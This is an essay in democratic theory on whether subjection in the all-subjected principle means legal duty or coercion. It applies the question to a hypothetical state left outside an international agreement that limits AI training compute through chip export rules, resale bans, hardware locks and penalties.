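# Legally bound or only constrained: what counts as subjection in the all-subjected principle, and what it means for states outside an AI agreement

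## The all-subjected principle and the state that stays outside

The all-subjected principle, a view in democratic theory, holds that all and only those who are subject to a decision should have a say in making it. Philosophers have mostly debated whether it gives a vote to resident foreigners, citizens who have moved abroad, and tourists, but the same question arises for states. Suppose some states agree to limit advanced AI and another declines to join. A treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it, so the outsider owes the members nothing under their agreement. But the members may control most of the chips used to train large AI systems, and their export rules then determine how far the outsider's own AI development can go. Whether this makes the outsider subject to the members' decisions depends on what subjection is. Some defenders of the principle think it means owing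 a legal duty. Others think it means being coerced, or living under power that other people control.

### The boundary problem

A democracy cannot hold its first vote until something has settled who may vote. Theorists call the group entitled to take part the demos, and the question of who should belong to it the democratic boundary problem. *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (Arrhenius 2018) uses Northern Ireland as an example. The Good Friday Agreement went to referendums in Northern Ireland and in the Republic of Ireland, while the people of Great Britain were represented only by their government. An old-style Unionist would have wanted a vote across the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps in Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would regard either boundary as arbitrary, though both might be good democrats. The problem also arises on a smaller scale. When Stockholm held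 a referendum on congestion charges, city residents could vote but commuters from the suburbs could not.

Letting the people decide who the people are does not help. A referendum on who may vote needs a list of voters, and a second referendum to settle that list needs a list of its own. Frederick Whelan, whose 1983 article gave the problem its name, concluded that democratic theory cannot solve it. So did Robert Dahl, the American political scientist whose work set off much of the later debate. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, thinks Whelan got stuck because he treated democracy as a procedure and nothing more. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had gone further down the same road and allowed every people to define itself however it liked, by race or religion or sex. Dahl's answer to Schumpeter was that Britain would then arguably have been a democracy by the end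 of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. If democracy also stands for certain values, equality above all, those values can guide the choice of voters and the regress need not start. Song's diagnosis is persuasive as far as it goes, though people who share the values still draw different boundaries from them. (Song herself ends up defending the territorial state.)

Most states use citizenship to decide who may vote. Beckman (2023), in *The Boundaries of Democracy*, objects that governments write the citizenship laws, so a rule that gives citizens the vote lets the government choose the demos. One of his examples is apartheid South Africa. A law of 1970 made black residents citizens of the Bantustans, small semi-autonomous regions that the government had created on its own territory, and the government could still insist that South African citizens had the vote. Calling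 that arrangement undemocratic, and not only racist, requires a test for membership that the government does not control.

A decision can also go wrong in ways other than who gets to vote. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, separates the constituency (who takes part) from the domain (where and to whom the decision applies) and the scope (which issues are on the agenda). When the three do not match, changing any of them may fix the problem. So people who complain that others are making rules for them may need a vote, or they may need those rules to reach less far.

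### Affected or subjected

Dahl supplied early versions of both leading answers to the boundary problem. In 1970 he wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government, which theorists now call the all-affected principle. Its appeal is clear in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy, in which activities in one society pollute another. It seems odd that the people breathing the smoke should have no say. But if failing to help somebody counts as affecting him, then a person who buys a candy bar affects the poor of South Asia, to whom she could have sent the money. Having a lot at stake also doesn't always entitle someone to a vote. As Miller points out, job candidates have a lot riding on the selection committee's decision. They can demand fair consideration, but nobody thinks they should sit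 on the committee.

The all-subjected principle starts from the idea of self-government, familiar from Rousseau and Kant. People govern themselves when those who make the rules are the same people who must live by them. In Beckman's version, the agents whose conduct a system of rules claims to regulate should be the ones who govern that system. Miller's justification focuses more on the individual. A government's laws shape a person's whole life by opening some options and closing others, which puts her at risk of domination. A say in making those laws gives her some protection, but never complete protection.

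Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, doubts that the appeal to autonomy works. A minority that loses a vote must still obey a law it thinks mistaken, and it is hard to see how voting keeps its members autonomous. She suspects that participation instead conveys equal status and gives people a sense of ownership over the result. A defender can reply that the "self" in self-government is the group and not each member. A club governs itself when its rules come from all and only the people they apply to, even if some of them are outvoted. This reply preserves the idea of self-government but doesn't explain what an outvoted member gains from it.

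Supporters also claim that their principle improves on the all-affected principle by not giving everyone a vote on everything. Far fewer people seem to be subject to a decision than affected by it. For example, acid rain from factories in the United States can fall on Canada without making Canadians subject to American law. On the all-subjected principle, the rain therefore gives Canadians no claim to vote in American elections, though they may have a claim to compensation.

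The size of this advantage is disputed. Goodin (2024), in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, imagines a country as closed as Japan just before Commodore Perry's arrival, where nothing the authorities did affected people outside. There, the same people would get a vote under either principle. Modern states, however, write some laws to cover foreigners abroad, such as laws against counterfeiting their currency or planning acts of terrorism anywhere. If a state subjects people to a law simply by claiming that it applies to them, a great many foreigners should have a vote on it. Song argues that the coercion-based version of the principle expands the vote in the same way, and counts this as a reason to reject that version. Miller replies that few non-Americans even know that the US government could charge them with various offences, and that such a hypothetical liability does not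 shape anyone's life in the way that makes subjection matter. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected principle, with subjection as one way of being affected, perhaps an especially serious one.

Underneath this dispute the two sides are using the word "subject" differently.

### What Dahl left undefined

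In his best-known formulation, from 1989, Dahl wrote that the demos should include "all adults subject to the binding collective decisions of the ...". Beckman finds that Dahl uses "subject" in several ways. People may be subject to a government and its laws, to rules, to binding decisions, or to the authority of the state, and in one place they are subject to laws in so far as they are "compelled to obey". Duty and compulsion do not always occur together. A tourist who parks illegally and flies home had a legal duty but felt no compulsion, because nobody will ever enforce the law against him. A shopkeeper who pays protection money to a gang is compelled to pay, although he has no duty to do so.

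Later writers have divided along these lines. Miller finds that the term can mean either having a legal obligation to follow a government's laws or facing institutions that can force one to follow them. Valentini distinguishes being coerced from receiving commands that count in practice as authoritative. Beckman bases his account on claimed authority, meaning a body's claim to a moral right to command certain people and have them obey. The choice rarely makes a difference within a single state, so theorists could leave the term unexamined for a long time without much harm. A resident of Sweden, for example, has duties under Swedish law, and the Swedish state both claims authority over her and will use force against her if it has to.

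Subjection may not always be enough to entitle someone to a say. Valentini's counterexamples are a teacher who claims authority to decide what goes into the exam without asking her pupils, and a householder who may have the police keep an intruder out without giving him a vote. Beckman can accommodate such cases because he treats the principle as a conditional presumption. It gives a strong but defeasible reason to include the subjects of a decision, and only where there is already some reason to make that decision democratically. An outside state that appeals to the principle therefore has to show both that it is subject to the members' decisions and that those decisions are of a kind that ought to be made democratically.

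The second question is whether the principle applies to states at all. *Equity Social Justice and the All Affected Principle* objects that the all-subjected principle remains tied to the project of democratizing nation-states. This is true of much of the literature, but Beckman applies the principle to any association that makes decisions by rules, from a scout club to the United Nations, and allows that the rules may regulate entities as well as people. Without some such extension, an outside state could speak only for the individuals who live in it.

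### One outside state and four measures

A hypothetical case shows what follows from the different meanings of "subject". Several states have formed an AI regime, which consists of an agreement limiting advanced AI and the controls that implement it. The agreement caps the size of training runs, the long computations that produce AI models, at the amount of computing that 100,000 advanced AI chips do in 30 days. The members' firms make nearly all of the world's supply of these chips. A state that has not joined wants 100,000 of them for a national AI programme, but without the members it can get only 10,000, from a small manufacturer elsewhere. It could reach the cap in 30 days with the chips it wants, but would need about 300 days with 10,000.

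Four measures restrict it:

- (a) The members forbid their own firms to sell it advanced chips.
- (b) The members' law forbids firms anywhere in the world to resell such chips to it.
- (c) Locks built into the members' chips disable them if anyone moves them there.
- (d) The members threaten it with penalties if it trains above the cap.

Measure (a) places a duty only on the members' firms. A chip-maker that sells to the outside state breaks the law of its own country, but the outside state breaks no law by asking to buy, or by buying from a firm willing to take the risk. Both still lose an option, since the firm loses a customer and the state loses the suppliers of 90,000 of the chips it wanted. One could say that the members have taken nothing from the state, because it never had a claim to other people's chips. One could also say that nine tenths of a national programme is a lot to lose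 through a decision made abroad.

The second measure reaches much further. The firms with a duty under (b) include a trading company in a third country that bought chips years ago, and also a trading company in the outside state itself. The members' law, made by foreign legislatures, requires the company in the outside state to refuse to sell to its own government. Its own country's law imposes no such duty and may even require it to fill the order. The outside state, as the buyer, still owes nothing under either law, but it loses the second-hand market. If the trading company is a state enterprise, though, it is harder to separate the state from the firm with the duty.

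With (c), it is hard to find anyone in the outside state who has a duty. The duty falls on the manufacturers, whom the members require to build in the lock, and after that no official has to command or threaten anybody. A chip that arrives in the outside state stops working, even if the buyer paid a fair price and broke no country's law, so the state loses the use of chips it may already own. The state might get round (a) or (b) by finding a firm willing to break the rules, but it can get round the lock only if its engineers can defeat it.

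None of these three measures applies the cap to the outside state, which could run its 10,000 chips for most of a year and exceed the cap without breaking any rule made for it. Only measure (d) demands that the state itself keep to the cap. That demand does not obviously create a duty, since the state never agreed to the cap and a threat of tariffs is not a law. The state can also still train its model and accept the penalty, though how much that freedom is worth depends on whether the penalty is, say, a two per cent tariff or a naval blockade.

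The members can answer any complaint about the four measures by saying that the outside state could have had a vote by joining. Valentini discusses a similar answer to EU citizens who lived in Britain and had no vote in the Brexit referendum: they could have become British. She sees some merit in it, but notes that many had not applied because they relied on rights that came with Britain's EU membership. A state that planned its AI programme around an open chip market could make a similar argument.

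A claim to a say also need not be a claim to a vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that in the acid rain case, fair and effective negotiation between Canada and the United States might be enough. The members could also, in Miller's terms, leave the constituency as it is and shrink the domain, by making rules only for their own territory and firms. They would then have to give up (b) and (d), but (a) and (c) would stand, and the outside state would still have its 10,000 chips.

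## Subjection as legal duty

On the most literal meaning of "subject", a person is subject to a rule when it places a duty on her, whether or not anyone enforces it. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, points out that different formulations of the all-subjected principle often amount to different principles, and distinguishes this "legally bound" version from the one based on coercion. Of the four measures, only (b), the worldwide ban on resale, plainly places a legal duty on anyone outside the members' territory.

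### Why a duty might be enough

In a working paper in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman 2022), Goodin and Arrhenius go through what being subject to a law could mean. They begin with the Oxford English Dictionary definition, which is to be under an obligation that the law imposes.

The case for stopping there rests on what it means to govern people by rules. Sweden has a law against jaywalking that carries no fine, and Singapore has one against taking durians, a notoriously smelly fruit, on buses. A passenger who leaves her durian at home because of the rule has let lawmakers decide for her. If she had no part in making the rule, other people have governed her on this small point without force. Most law-abiding people encounter most laws this way. A test based on force would count someone who smuggled a durian onto the bus as subjected, but not the passenger who obeyed.

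Enforcement can also change while the law stays the same. In 2012 the Obama administration announced that it would not prosecute or expel certain people who had entered the United States illegally as children. The Trump administration later withdrew the policy. Goodin and Arrhenius think that these people remained subject to immigration law despite the policy, and this seems right. It would be odd to say that they stopped being subject to the law during several years of leniency and became subject to it again under a new president.

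The duty view also distinguishes subjection from mere effects, as in the acid rain case. In an example from Beckman, when a state raises its labour-safety standards, its exports may cost more, but customers abroad have no legal duty to obey its legislature.

Legal duty can also explain who should not have a vote. William Cobbett, the English radical, argued in 1830 that insane people should not vote because "the law demands no duty at their hands". Few people today would accept his premise or want his conclusion, but his reasoning is that of the all-subjected principle. By that principle, apartheid South Africa's electoral law was wrong both to deny a vote on certain laws to the people who had a duty to obey them and to give one to people who had no such duty. Goodin and Arrhenius consider whether including voters who aren't bound by a law does any harm. People whom a law neither binds nor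 affects might stay at home or vote at random, and random votes cancel out. This doesn't excuse apartheid, because white voters had a great deal to gain from the laws they made for others.

### Prosecution, application, exposure

Under the opening definition in Goodin and Arrhenius, a person is subject to a law if she would be liable to prosecution for acting against it. "Liable" here means legally answerable, however unlikely a trial is. A burglar whom the police will never catch is still liable, because the courts could apply the law to him if he were brought before them. The definition also has to cover laws that do not exist yet. Nobody is subject to a law before it is enacted, and a vote afterwards comes too late, so the principle must apply to those who would be subject to the law if it passed.

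Defining subjection as liability to prosecution leaves out laws that give people powers without imposing duties. The law of wills, for example, does not require anyone to write a will, but courts will treat a will as binding if it is made correctly, with the right number of witnesses. To cover such laws, the paper offers a broader definition, under which a person is subject to a law if she would be liable to have it applied to her, either for breaching a duty or for using a power. The paper suggests that the principle may not need this addition, since a law that only confers powers does not constrain anyone. The addition could also extend the vote too widely. An Australian author may sign a contract with a British publisher under which the law of England and Wales governs any dispute. It is hard to believe that signing it entitles her to vote on English contract law, let alone on everything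 else that Parliament does.

Goodin and Arrhenius's remaining definition makes a person subject to a law if breaking it would expose her to the coercive institutions that enforce it. The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1786 that an individual can be subject to a sovereign only as far as the sovereign has the physical power to hurt him. They argue that this definition hardly limits the number of subjects, though people find it tempting because it seems to. If someone in Australia opens a betting site based in Sweden, the Swedish authorities can close it, even if they cannot collect a fine from him or jail him. A tourist in South Africa is exposed to the South African police. Beckman added a legal duty to the requirement in a 2014 article, but both people would still count as subjects.

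Defining subjection as exposure to enforcement also loses what was attractive about defining it as duty. If nothing happens to bus passengers who carry durians, nobody is subject to the durian rule under this definition. Anyone persuaded by the example of the obedient passenger should stay with liability to prosecution, understood broadly enough to include laws that carry no penalty, since courts can still find that someone has failed to comply with them.

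### Who has the duty

Whether a law puts a duty on a person depends on two sets of conditions. Jurisdictional conditions determine whom and what the state claims legal power over, usually the people on its territory or its citizens. Content conditions are set by the terms of the law and specify who has the duty by characteristics such as age, sex or activity. The American conscription law of 1917 required men between twenty-one and thirty to register. Age and sex were content conditions, and an unstated jurisdictional condition limited the duty to residents of the United States.

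A law can lack either kind of condition. The law against theft has no content conditions, since it forbids everyone in the country to steal. Other laws have no jurisdictional conditions. The courts of any state could traditionally try pirates, and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 prohibits anyone anywhere from giving material support to terrorists.

Goodin and Arrhenius then ask how the conditions relate to the duty, and borrow a distinction from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Let x be a person, y the conditions, and Ox the obligation that the law imposes on x. The possible readings are:

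- Narrow scope: for all x, if y, then Ox.
- Wide scope: for all x, Ox if y.
- Mixed scope: for all x, if the jurisdictional conditions hold, then Ox if the content conditions hold.

The narrow and wide formulas look similar but put the conditions in different places. On the narrow reading, a person has no duty until she meets the conditions. On the wide reading, everyone already has a duty, which is to do such and such if they meet the conditions. Someone who does not meet them complies without doing anything.

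Swedish law requires drivers to wear seat belts. The jurisdictional condition of this law is being in Sweden, and the content condition is driving. Suppose Elsa drives in Sweden, Nils lives there but has never driven, and Ruth lives in Australia. The readings differ over which of them are subject to the law.

| | Narrow scope | Wide scope | Mixed scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa, who drives in Sweden | Subject | Subject | Subject |
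| Nils, who lives in Sweden but never drives | Not subject | Subject | Subject |
| Ruth, who lives in Australia | Not subject | Subject | Not subject |

The narrow reading takes away a vote that Nils now has and would require a separate electoral roll for almost every law. Some results might be welcome, such as leaving the women of Iran to decide whether the law should require women to dress modestly. Others are bizarre. Britain used to make some foreign residents register with the police, and on the narrow reading only foreigners should have voted on that rule. The wide reading restores Nils's vote but also gives one to Ruth, because she has a duty to wear a seat belt if she ever drives in Sweden, a duty she has fulfilled all her life by staying in Australia.

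Goodin and Arrhenius regard the mixed reading as the all-subjected principle's best hope of matching current practice, because it comes closest to the electorates that democracies have. But they object that defenders argue in a circle if they read jurisdictional conditions narrowly to fit current practice, since that fit is part of their case for the principle.

A defender could also argue from the way laws are drafted. "Drivers in Sweden must wear seat belts" has a content condition, but "Nobody in Sweden may drive without a seat belt" has none, so Nils is subject to the second law even on the narrow reading, just as he is subject to the law against theft. Both sentences require the same conduct, and a person's vote should not depend on which one the drafter preferred. This is a fair argument for treating Nils as a subject, and it does not appeal to current practice.

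The same argument also works for Ruth. "Nobody may drive in Sweden without a seat belt" requires the same conduct, but it applies to people everywhere, because Sweden is now only the place where the forbidden act would happen. Goodin and Arrhenius raise this problem with an example about online betting. A law that forbids people living in Sweden to run a betting site does not concern an Australian bookmaker, but a law that forbids anyone to run such a site in Sweden does, because he could open one there without leaving home. So the wording of the law cannot justify including Nils and excluding Ruth.

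Duties that arise later make the line harder to draw. Some laws apply to a fixed group, such as the 2020 law that sent payments to people who had filed a tax return for 2019. Most apply to whoever comes to meet their conditions. Within a year, a seventeen-year-old American man will have to register for the draft without doing anything to bring that duty about, and it seems harsh to deny him a say because his birthday falls after the vote. But if future duties count, Ruth might also count as subject to Swedish driving law, because she might move to Sweden and learn to drive. Goodin and Arrhenius suggest that subjection may come in degrees, and that someone who must take two steps before she could break a law is less subject to it than someone who need take only one. Ruth would then be less subject than Nils, since he would only have to start driving and she would have to move first.

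They also borrow an argument from nuisance law for giving newcomers less. Someone who builds a house beside a factory that already gives off fumes has a weaker complaint than someone whose house was there first. Likewise, a bookmaker who moves to Sweden knowing that it bans betting sites could have avoided the ban by staying away. The argument does not apply when the rule is made after the person has made her plans.

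### Votes for everyone everywhere

In a 2016 article, Goodin drew the most far-reaching conclusion from the duty view. His main examples were laws for which states claim universal jurisdiction, the right to prosecute an offence wherever it happens and whoever commits it. All states reportedly claim it over piracy, and many claim it over genocide, torture and war crimes. According to Beckman, Goodin argues that such laws impose duties on "everyone, everywhere", so a state that follows the all-subjected principle must let foreigners abroad vote on them. Goodin considers a person whom a law hardly affects "still subject to it", so in his view it doesn't matter that most foreigners will never be tried under these laws.

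The conclusion follows directly from the premises. In another paper in Bowman's collection, Goodin recalls that when he presents it, people who had defended the present electorate by appealing to the all-subjected principle tend to drop the principle "quick-smart" or redefine it to avoid the conclusion. A defender of the principle who is happy to let foreigners vote can accept the conclusion.

Beckman replies in part that fewer laws are universal than Goodin supposes. Universal jurisdiction over piracy covers international waters but not a lake or a shoreline. Swedish law makes sex with a child an offence wherever it happens, but prosecutors may act only if the suspect is in Sweden. The piracy example is weak because anyone could go to the high seas, and on a wide reading everyone has a duty not to commit piracy if they do. The Swedish condition limits enforcement but does not change the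 duty. Beckman himself concedes that a person can be subject to a law without facing prosecution, so neither example does much to weaken Goodin's conclusion.

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that a state's border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, and that foreigners should therefore share in deciding them. His critics answered that the principle behind this argument would also give foreigners a vote on the state's domestic laws, which they considered absurd. In 2021 he replied that domestic laws should be read narrowly. On that reading, a law limited to Swedish territory puts no duty on Ruth, not even a conditional one, so she can have a claim to a say over Sweden's border controls without having one over its seat belt laws.

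Abizadeh, as Beckman reports him, argues for the narrow reading by imagining a state that rewards people for complying with its laws. People comply with a law against murder by not murdering anyone. If one country's law against murder applied to everyone in the world, everyone who had not committed murder would have complied with it, and a government that decided to reward compliance would owe a payment to almost the entire human race. Abizadeh finds this absurd and concludes that the law's requirement does not extend to everyone in the world.

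Beckman doubts this test because legal systems hardly ever reward compliance, and if one did, we might deny that paying everyone was absurd. His doubt seems reasonable. A finance ministry could have good reasons not to send money to Australia, whatever it thought about the logic of criminal law. The test also threatens to exclude Nils. If Sweden rewarded people for obeying the seat-belt law, paying a man who had never driven would seem almost as odd as paying Ruth. Anyone who uses our reaction to exclude her has to explain why the same reaction does not exclude him. Otherwise, we return to the narrow reading of content conditions, with its separate electoral roll for each law.

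Inoue (2024), in *The Proper Scope of the All-Subjected Principle*, defends Abizadeh's conclusion about borders but rejects Abizadeh's own defense of it, because he thinks the narrow reading of territorially limited laws is not a plausible answer to the critics. He proposes instead that a person can be subject to a law in either of two ways, one matching the narrow reading and the other a qualified version of the wide reading. A person who meets a law's conditions would be subject to it, but a person who doesn't meet them might be subject to it too. The proposal depends on the qualification, because without it Ruth and everyone else on earth would meet the wide condition, and the narrow condition would be redundant.

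Even if Abizadeh is right, his reading answers the worry only for laws that have a jurisdictional condition, by making that condition decide who has the duty. A law against torture that applies everywhere has no such condition, so the foreigners in Goodin's argument still have their claim. A defender of the duty view who wants to reject that claim has to deny that the foreigners have the duty.

### Duties without authority

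One objection is that a legislature can write down a duty without creating one. Goodin and Arrhenius imagine that Sweden makes it a crime to run an online betting site anywhere in the world. The law purports to bind a bookmaker in Sydney whose customers are all Australian. If Sweden has no authority over him, the law doesn't change what he ought to do, and he may need no vote on a duty he does not have. They think he might still have a complaint, because it is presumptuous to lay down duties for people outside one's authority, and even more so without giving them a vote.

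Counting only actual duties would let a government answer its people's demand for the vote by pointing to its own illegitimacy. Many people would deny that the apartheid government had any moral authority over black South Africans. If laws without moral authority create no duties in the relevant sense, apartheid laws did not subject black South Africans to anything, and excluding them from the vote did not violate the all-subjected principle. To avoid this result, the duty view has to count legal duties, meaning duties that are valid by the rules of some legal system, whether or not that system deserves obedience.

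But legal systems disagree. The bookmaker has a duty under Swedish law and none under Australian law, and nobody can say whether the duty is real without first choosing a legal system. Companies sometimes face duties that conflict. Beckman reports that American courts in 2015 ordered the French bank BNP Paribas to pay 10 billion dollars for violating sanctions against Sudan, Iran and Cuba. The European Union forbids European companies to comply with extraterritorial American sanctions of this kind and bars its courts from giving effect to them.

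In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may legislate for conduct abroad unless some rule of international law forbids it, so international law does not settle the matter in favour of the home state alone. The legislating state may not enforce its law on another state's territory without that state's consent, and the other state can refuse to recognise the law. Beckman concludes that such laws do not subject foreigners in the way that would entitle them to a vote. But Beckman thinks subjection depends on claimed authority rather than on legal duty alone, and someone who thinks legal duty is enough cannot obviously rely on his conclusion. If a court in the lawmaker's country would treat the bookmaker as an offender, he is liable in exactly the sense that Goodin and Arrhenius began with. A defender of the duty view would more naturally say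 that the bookmaker has a claim against Sweden, which Sweden could perhaps meet by withdrawing the rule.

### What follows for the outside state

On this view the outside state has no claim over (a), which binds only the members' own firms. It is like people who live downstream from a factory. Goodin and Arrhenius point out that a law on water pollution puts duties on those who might pollute and none on those who drink the water, so on a narrow reading only the polluters get a vote. They call this sort of result a "serious embarrassment" for the principle. On a fully wide reading, the outside state would also have a duty not to sell itself chips if it were a chip-maker in a member country. But that duty has nothing to do with its complaint, which is that it cannot buy chips.

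Measure (b) also gives the outside state no duty, but it gives one to resellers abroad. The members' law has no jurisdictional condition, so Abizadeh's reading cannot exclude them. The duty falls on firms that have advanced chips to sell if the law is read narrowly, and on every firm in the world if it is read widely, including a bakery that would have to acquire chips before it could break the rule. If it matters how many steps a firm is from being able to break the rule, the bakery is less subject than the trading company. The trading company that bought its chips years ago has a particularly good case, since it bought them before the rule existed. A firm that buys chips now, knowing about the rule, is more like the person who builds beside the factory.

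The reseller in the outside state has a duty of its own under the members' law, though its government may deny this. The reseller has a claim to a say if purported duties count as subjection, but it may not if the members must first show that they have authority over it. Any claim would concern the resale rule, not the members' laws in general. Miller has suggested that outsiders get a presumptive claim to a vote when a state's laws, or a significant portion of them, are applied to them, and one foreign rule would hardly qualify. Goodin and Arrhenius object to counting laws, since a legislature can put the same duties into one statute or ten. To a company that only trades chips, one rule may matter more than all the other laws. They admit, though, that a test of importance is already close to a test of how much the law affects someone. If the outside state owns the company, its government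 may be able to speak through it, but otherwise the claim is the company's.

Nobody in the outside state has a claim over (c), since the locks put nobody there under a duty. This result is hard to accept when the lock is compared with a law. Suppose the members had instead forbidden engineers in the outside state to run the chips. The engineers would have had a legal duty and, if purported duties count, a claim to a say, even though they could have ignored the rule. With the lock, they cannot run the chips and have no claim. A lawmaker who wanted a smaller demos could therefore shrink it by replacing rules with hardware.

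The verdict on (d) depends on what the members enact, since a threat alone creates no legal duty. If they carry out the threat through a tariff, the duty to pay falls on whoever imports the goods. The outside state can then exceed the cap without breaking any law, so on this view it has no claim, however high the tariff. If the members' legislatures also make it an offence for anyone, anywhere, to train above the cap, the laboratories in the outside state have a duty under foreign law. They then have the same claim as the bookmaker in Sydney, even if the members never impose a penalty.

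## Subjection as coercion

On the coercion view, people are subject to a decision when others use or threaten force to make them comply with it. Punishment therefore matters a great deal on this view, unlike on the duty view. The view is appealing because locking people up needs justification more than almost anything else governments do, and those who face such treatment seem to deserve a say in the rules behind it. Philosophers have debated the view mostly in connection with immigration, where the people facing force are foreigners.

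### Why borders might coerce foreigners

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues that a democratic state has no right to settle its border policy by itself. He relies on four premises:

1. Coercion invades the autonomy of everyone subject to it.
2. A state must therefore justify its coercion to all of those people, or stop coercing them.
3. For a democrat, justifying it to them means giving them a say in the decision.
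4. Border controls subject foreigners to coercion as well as citizens.

It follows that the state owes foreigners a say in its border controls.

The third premise separates democrats from other liberals. A liberal may be satisfied with laws that good reasons could justify to everyone, even if an enlightened autocrat wrote them. Abizadeh thinks a democrat must also want the people under the laws to take part in making them. He argues that people who already believe in democracy cannot consistently shut foreigners out of this decision, but he doesn't defend democracy itself. He doesn't ask for a global referendum, but would give the smallest say to foreigners who have little use for the option of entering, more to those who need it to have a decent range of choices, and perhaps the most to citizens. An institution representing both foreigners and citizens might also hand the decision back to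 each state.

The first premise comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that autonomous people partly shape their own lives. To do so, they need the mental capacities to form and pursue plans, an adequate range of valuable options, and independence, which means that nobody subjects them to their will through coercion or manipulation. Coercion only sometimes damages the first two, since a person can lose an option and still have plenty left. But Abizadeh holds that it always invades independence, even that of a slave whose master gives him many options. It therefore also matters who or what removed an option, since a roadblock puts drivers under someone's will and a landslide that closes the road does not.

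States coerce people in two ways. In a coercive act, their agents take an option away directly, for example by holding a migrant back or putting her in a cell. In a coercive threat, the state announces what it will do to anyone who takes the option. Let P be whoever makes the threat, Q the person who receives it, A the action that P wants to discourage and X the consequence. In Abizadeh's definition, P's threat subjects Q to coercion only if:

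1. P tells Q that it intends to bring about X if Q does A.
2. Q thinks that doing A and suffering X is worse than avoiding both, so that X gives her a reason not to do A.
3. P makes the threat because it believes that X gives her this reason.
4. Q believes that P can bring about X and will do so if she does A.

These conditions are enough if the consequence X is physical force against Q. In a note, Abizadeh adds that they are also enough if X leaves Q with too few valuable options or removes an option fundamental to her plans.

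P actually coerces Q only if she refrains from A at least partly to avoid X, but Abizadeh thinks that being subject to the threat entitles her to a justification even if the threat does not work. On his view, the United States owes one to Mexicans and Zambians whom its agents stop at the border, to those who stay away for fear of the penalty, to those who slip across, and to those who never thought of going. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that most theorists use the word more narrowly and see no coercion until the victim gives in. That makes sense when the question is whether to excuse her for what she then did, but less sense when the question is who is owed a justification, because a government that bans public speeches has as much to justify to the person who speaks anyway as to the one who keeps quiet.

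### Miller on prevention

Miller (2010), in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, rejects the fourth premise. He thinks that border controls may restrict foreigners' freedom, but that they prevent rather than coerce. For him, coercion means "forcing a person to do some relatively specific thing" (quoted in Bloks 2024, *Democratic Boundary Problems*), while prevention closes one option and leaves the person to choose among the others. A highwayman who says "your money or your life" leaves his victim with one sensible thing to do. A traveller turned away by Canada can go to many other countries or stay at home, so in Miller's view she is still running her own life and has no claim to a say in Canada's border policy. He makes an exception for cases where prevention leaves people without an adequate range of options.

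In one of Miller's examples, Jane tells Peter that she will go to dinner with him at any restaurant except a particular Thai one. She has made one option less attractive but has hardly coerced him. Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, agrees, but then supposes that Jane credibly threatens to kill Peter if he eats at the Thai restaurant. Peter can still eat anywhere else in town, so Miller's definition implies that Jane has only prevented him from eating there rather than coerced him, which very few people would accept as a description of a death threat.

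Abizadeh traces the mistake to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek thought that taxes coerce people, because nobody can avoid them, but that a general law against murder does not, because anyone can avoid the penalty by not murdering. Abizadeh answers that someone who obeys the law for fear of prison has avoided prison but not the threat. Miller had made the same point against Hayek in 1989, and Abizadeh quotes it in his reply to Miller.

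Abizadeh also thinks that Miller's definition would exempt far too much law from democratic control. Miller imagines an obnoxious neighbour who keeps trying to get into his house, and says that he owes the neighbour no democratic justification for keeping him out. Abizadeh agrees, but argues that the law of trespass, which entitles Miller to use force, does need democratic justification, as does the rest of property law. Most property law tells people what not to do. If such rules prevent without coercing, and only coercion calls for democracy, an autocrat could write much of the criminal code and democrats would have no grounds to object. Miller can answer this, since he justifies the vote by the way a government's laws, taken together, shape a person's whole life. Residents would then have a vote even if no single prohibition coerced them. Foreigners at the border, who face only one or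 two of those laws, would still have none.

Another of Miller's examples is more troublesome for Abizadeh. A landowner threatens to shoot anyone who sets foot on his remote Scottish island. Life goes on as before for everyone except the half a dozen people who might want to visit, and Miller asks in what sense the landowner has invaded the others' independence. Abizadeh replies that he himself is at least as likely to take an interest in landing on the island as in murdering someone, yet the law against murder still coerces him. This reply will persuade only people who already think the law against murder coerces those who would never kill. The disagreement may not matter much in practice, though, because Abizadeh would give the smallest say to people who have no use for the option being denied.

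### Which coercion counts

On Abizadeh's account, a country coerces even a tourist who spends a weekend there. Miglino (2021), in *A Proposed Solution to the Democratic Boundary Problem*, tries to explain why the tourist should nevertheless have no vote. He measures coercion by the importance of the part of life it affects, the number of rules it involves and how long the threat lasts. If the country punishes smoking with ten years in prison, the tourist cannot seriously consider a cigarette, but he can smoke again when he gets home in a few days. Traffic rules are numerous and apply for as long as a person drives, but the motorway speed limit seldom matters to her plans. A law that made every citizen wear a uniform every day would be only one rule, but it would matter a great deal because many people express their religion or politics in what they wear. Miglino concludes that coercion must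 be both important and lasting to support a claim to a say, but that a single rule can be enough. He holds that a person's say should be proportional to how her situation scores on all three criteria.

By this measure, would-be migrants have a claim against border controls, and the outside state would have a reasonable claim too. A cap on training is one rule, but it could last for decades. Miglino counts a part of life as important if people need freedom in it to be free elsewhere, or if they see freedom in it as a matter of dignity. A government could say both about AI if its economy and defences came to depend on the technology. Both would be harder to say of a country that wanted one large model for prestige, although prestige is fairly close to dignity.

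Bloks thinks that Abizadeh's four conditions are too broad for another reason. If someone threatens to call the police unless the obnoxious neighbour leaves, her threat meets the conditions, but it doesn't bring him under her will, because he already had a duty to stay out. Bloks calls this a warning threat. A threat is of this kind if the person who receives it already has a duty to do what it demands, the person who makes it has the standing to enforce that duty or to ask others to enforce it, and the consequence is proportionate. Threatening to kill the neighbour would be disproportionate. So would the Scottish landowner's threat to shoot visitors, though he could threaten to send them home. On this view, states coerce refugees at their borders, because refugees have no duty to stay away. Other migrants plausibly do have such a duty, so a state coerces them only if it threatens something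 disproportionate. Bloks gives Australia's detention islands as an example.

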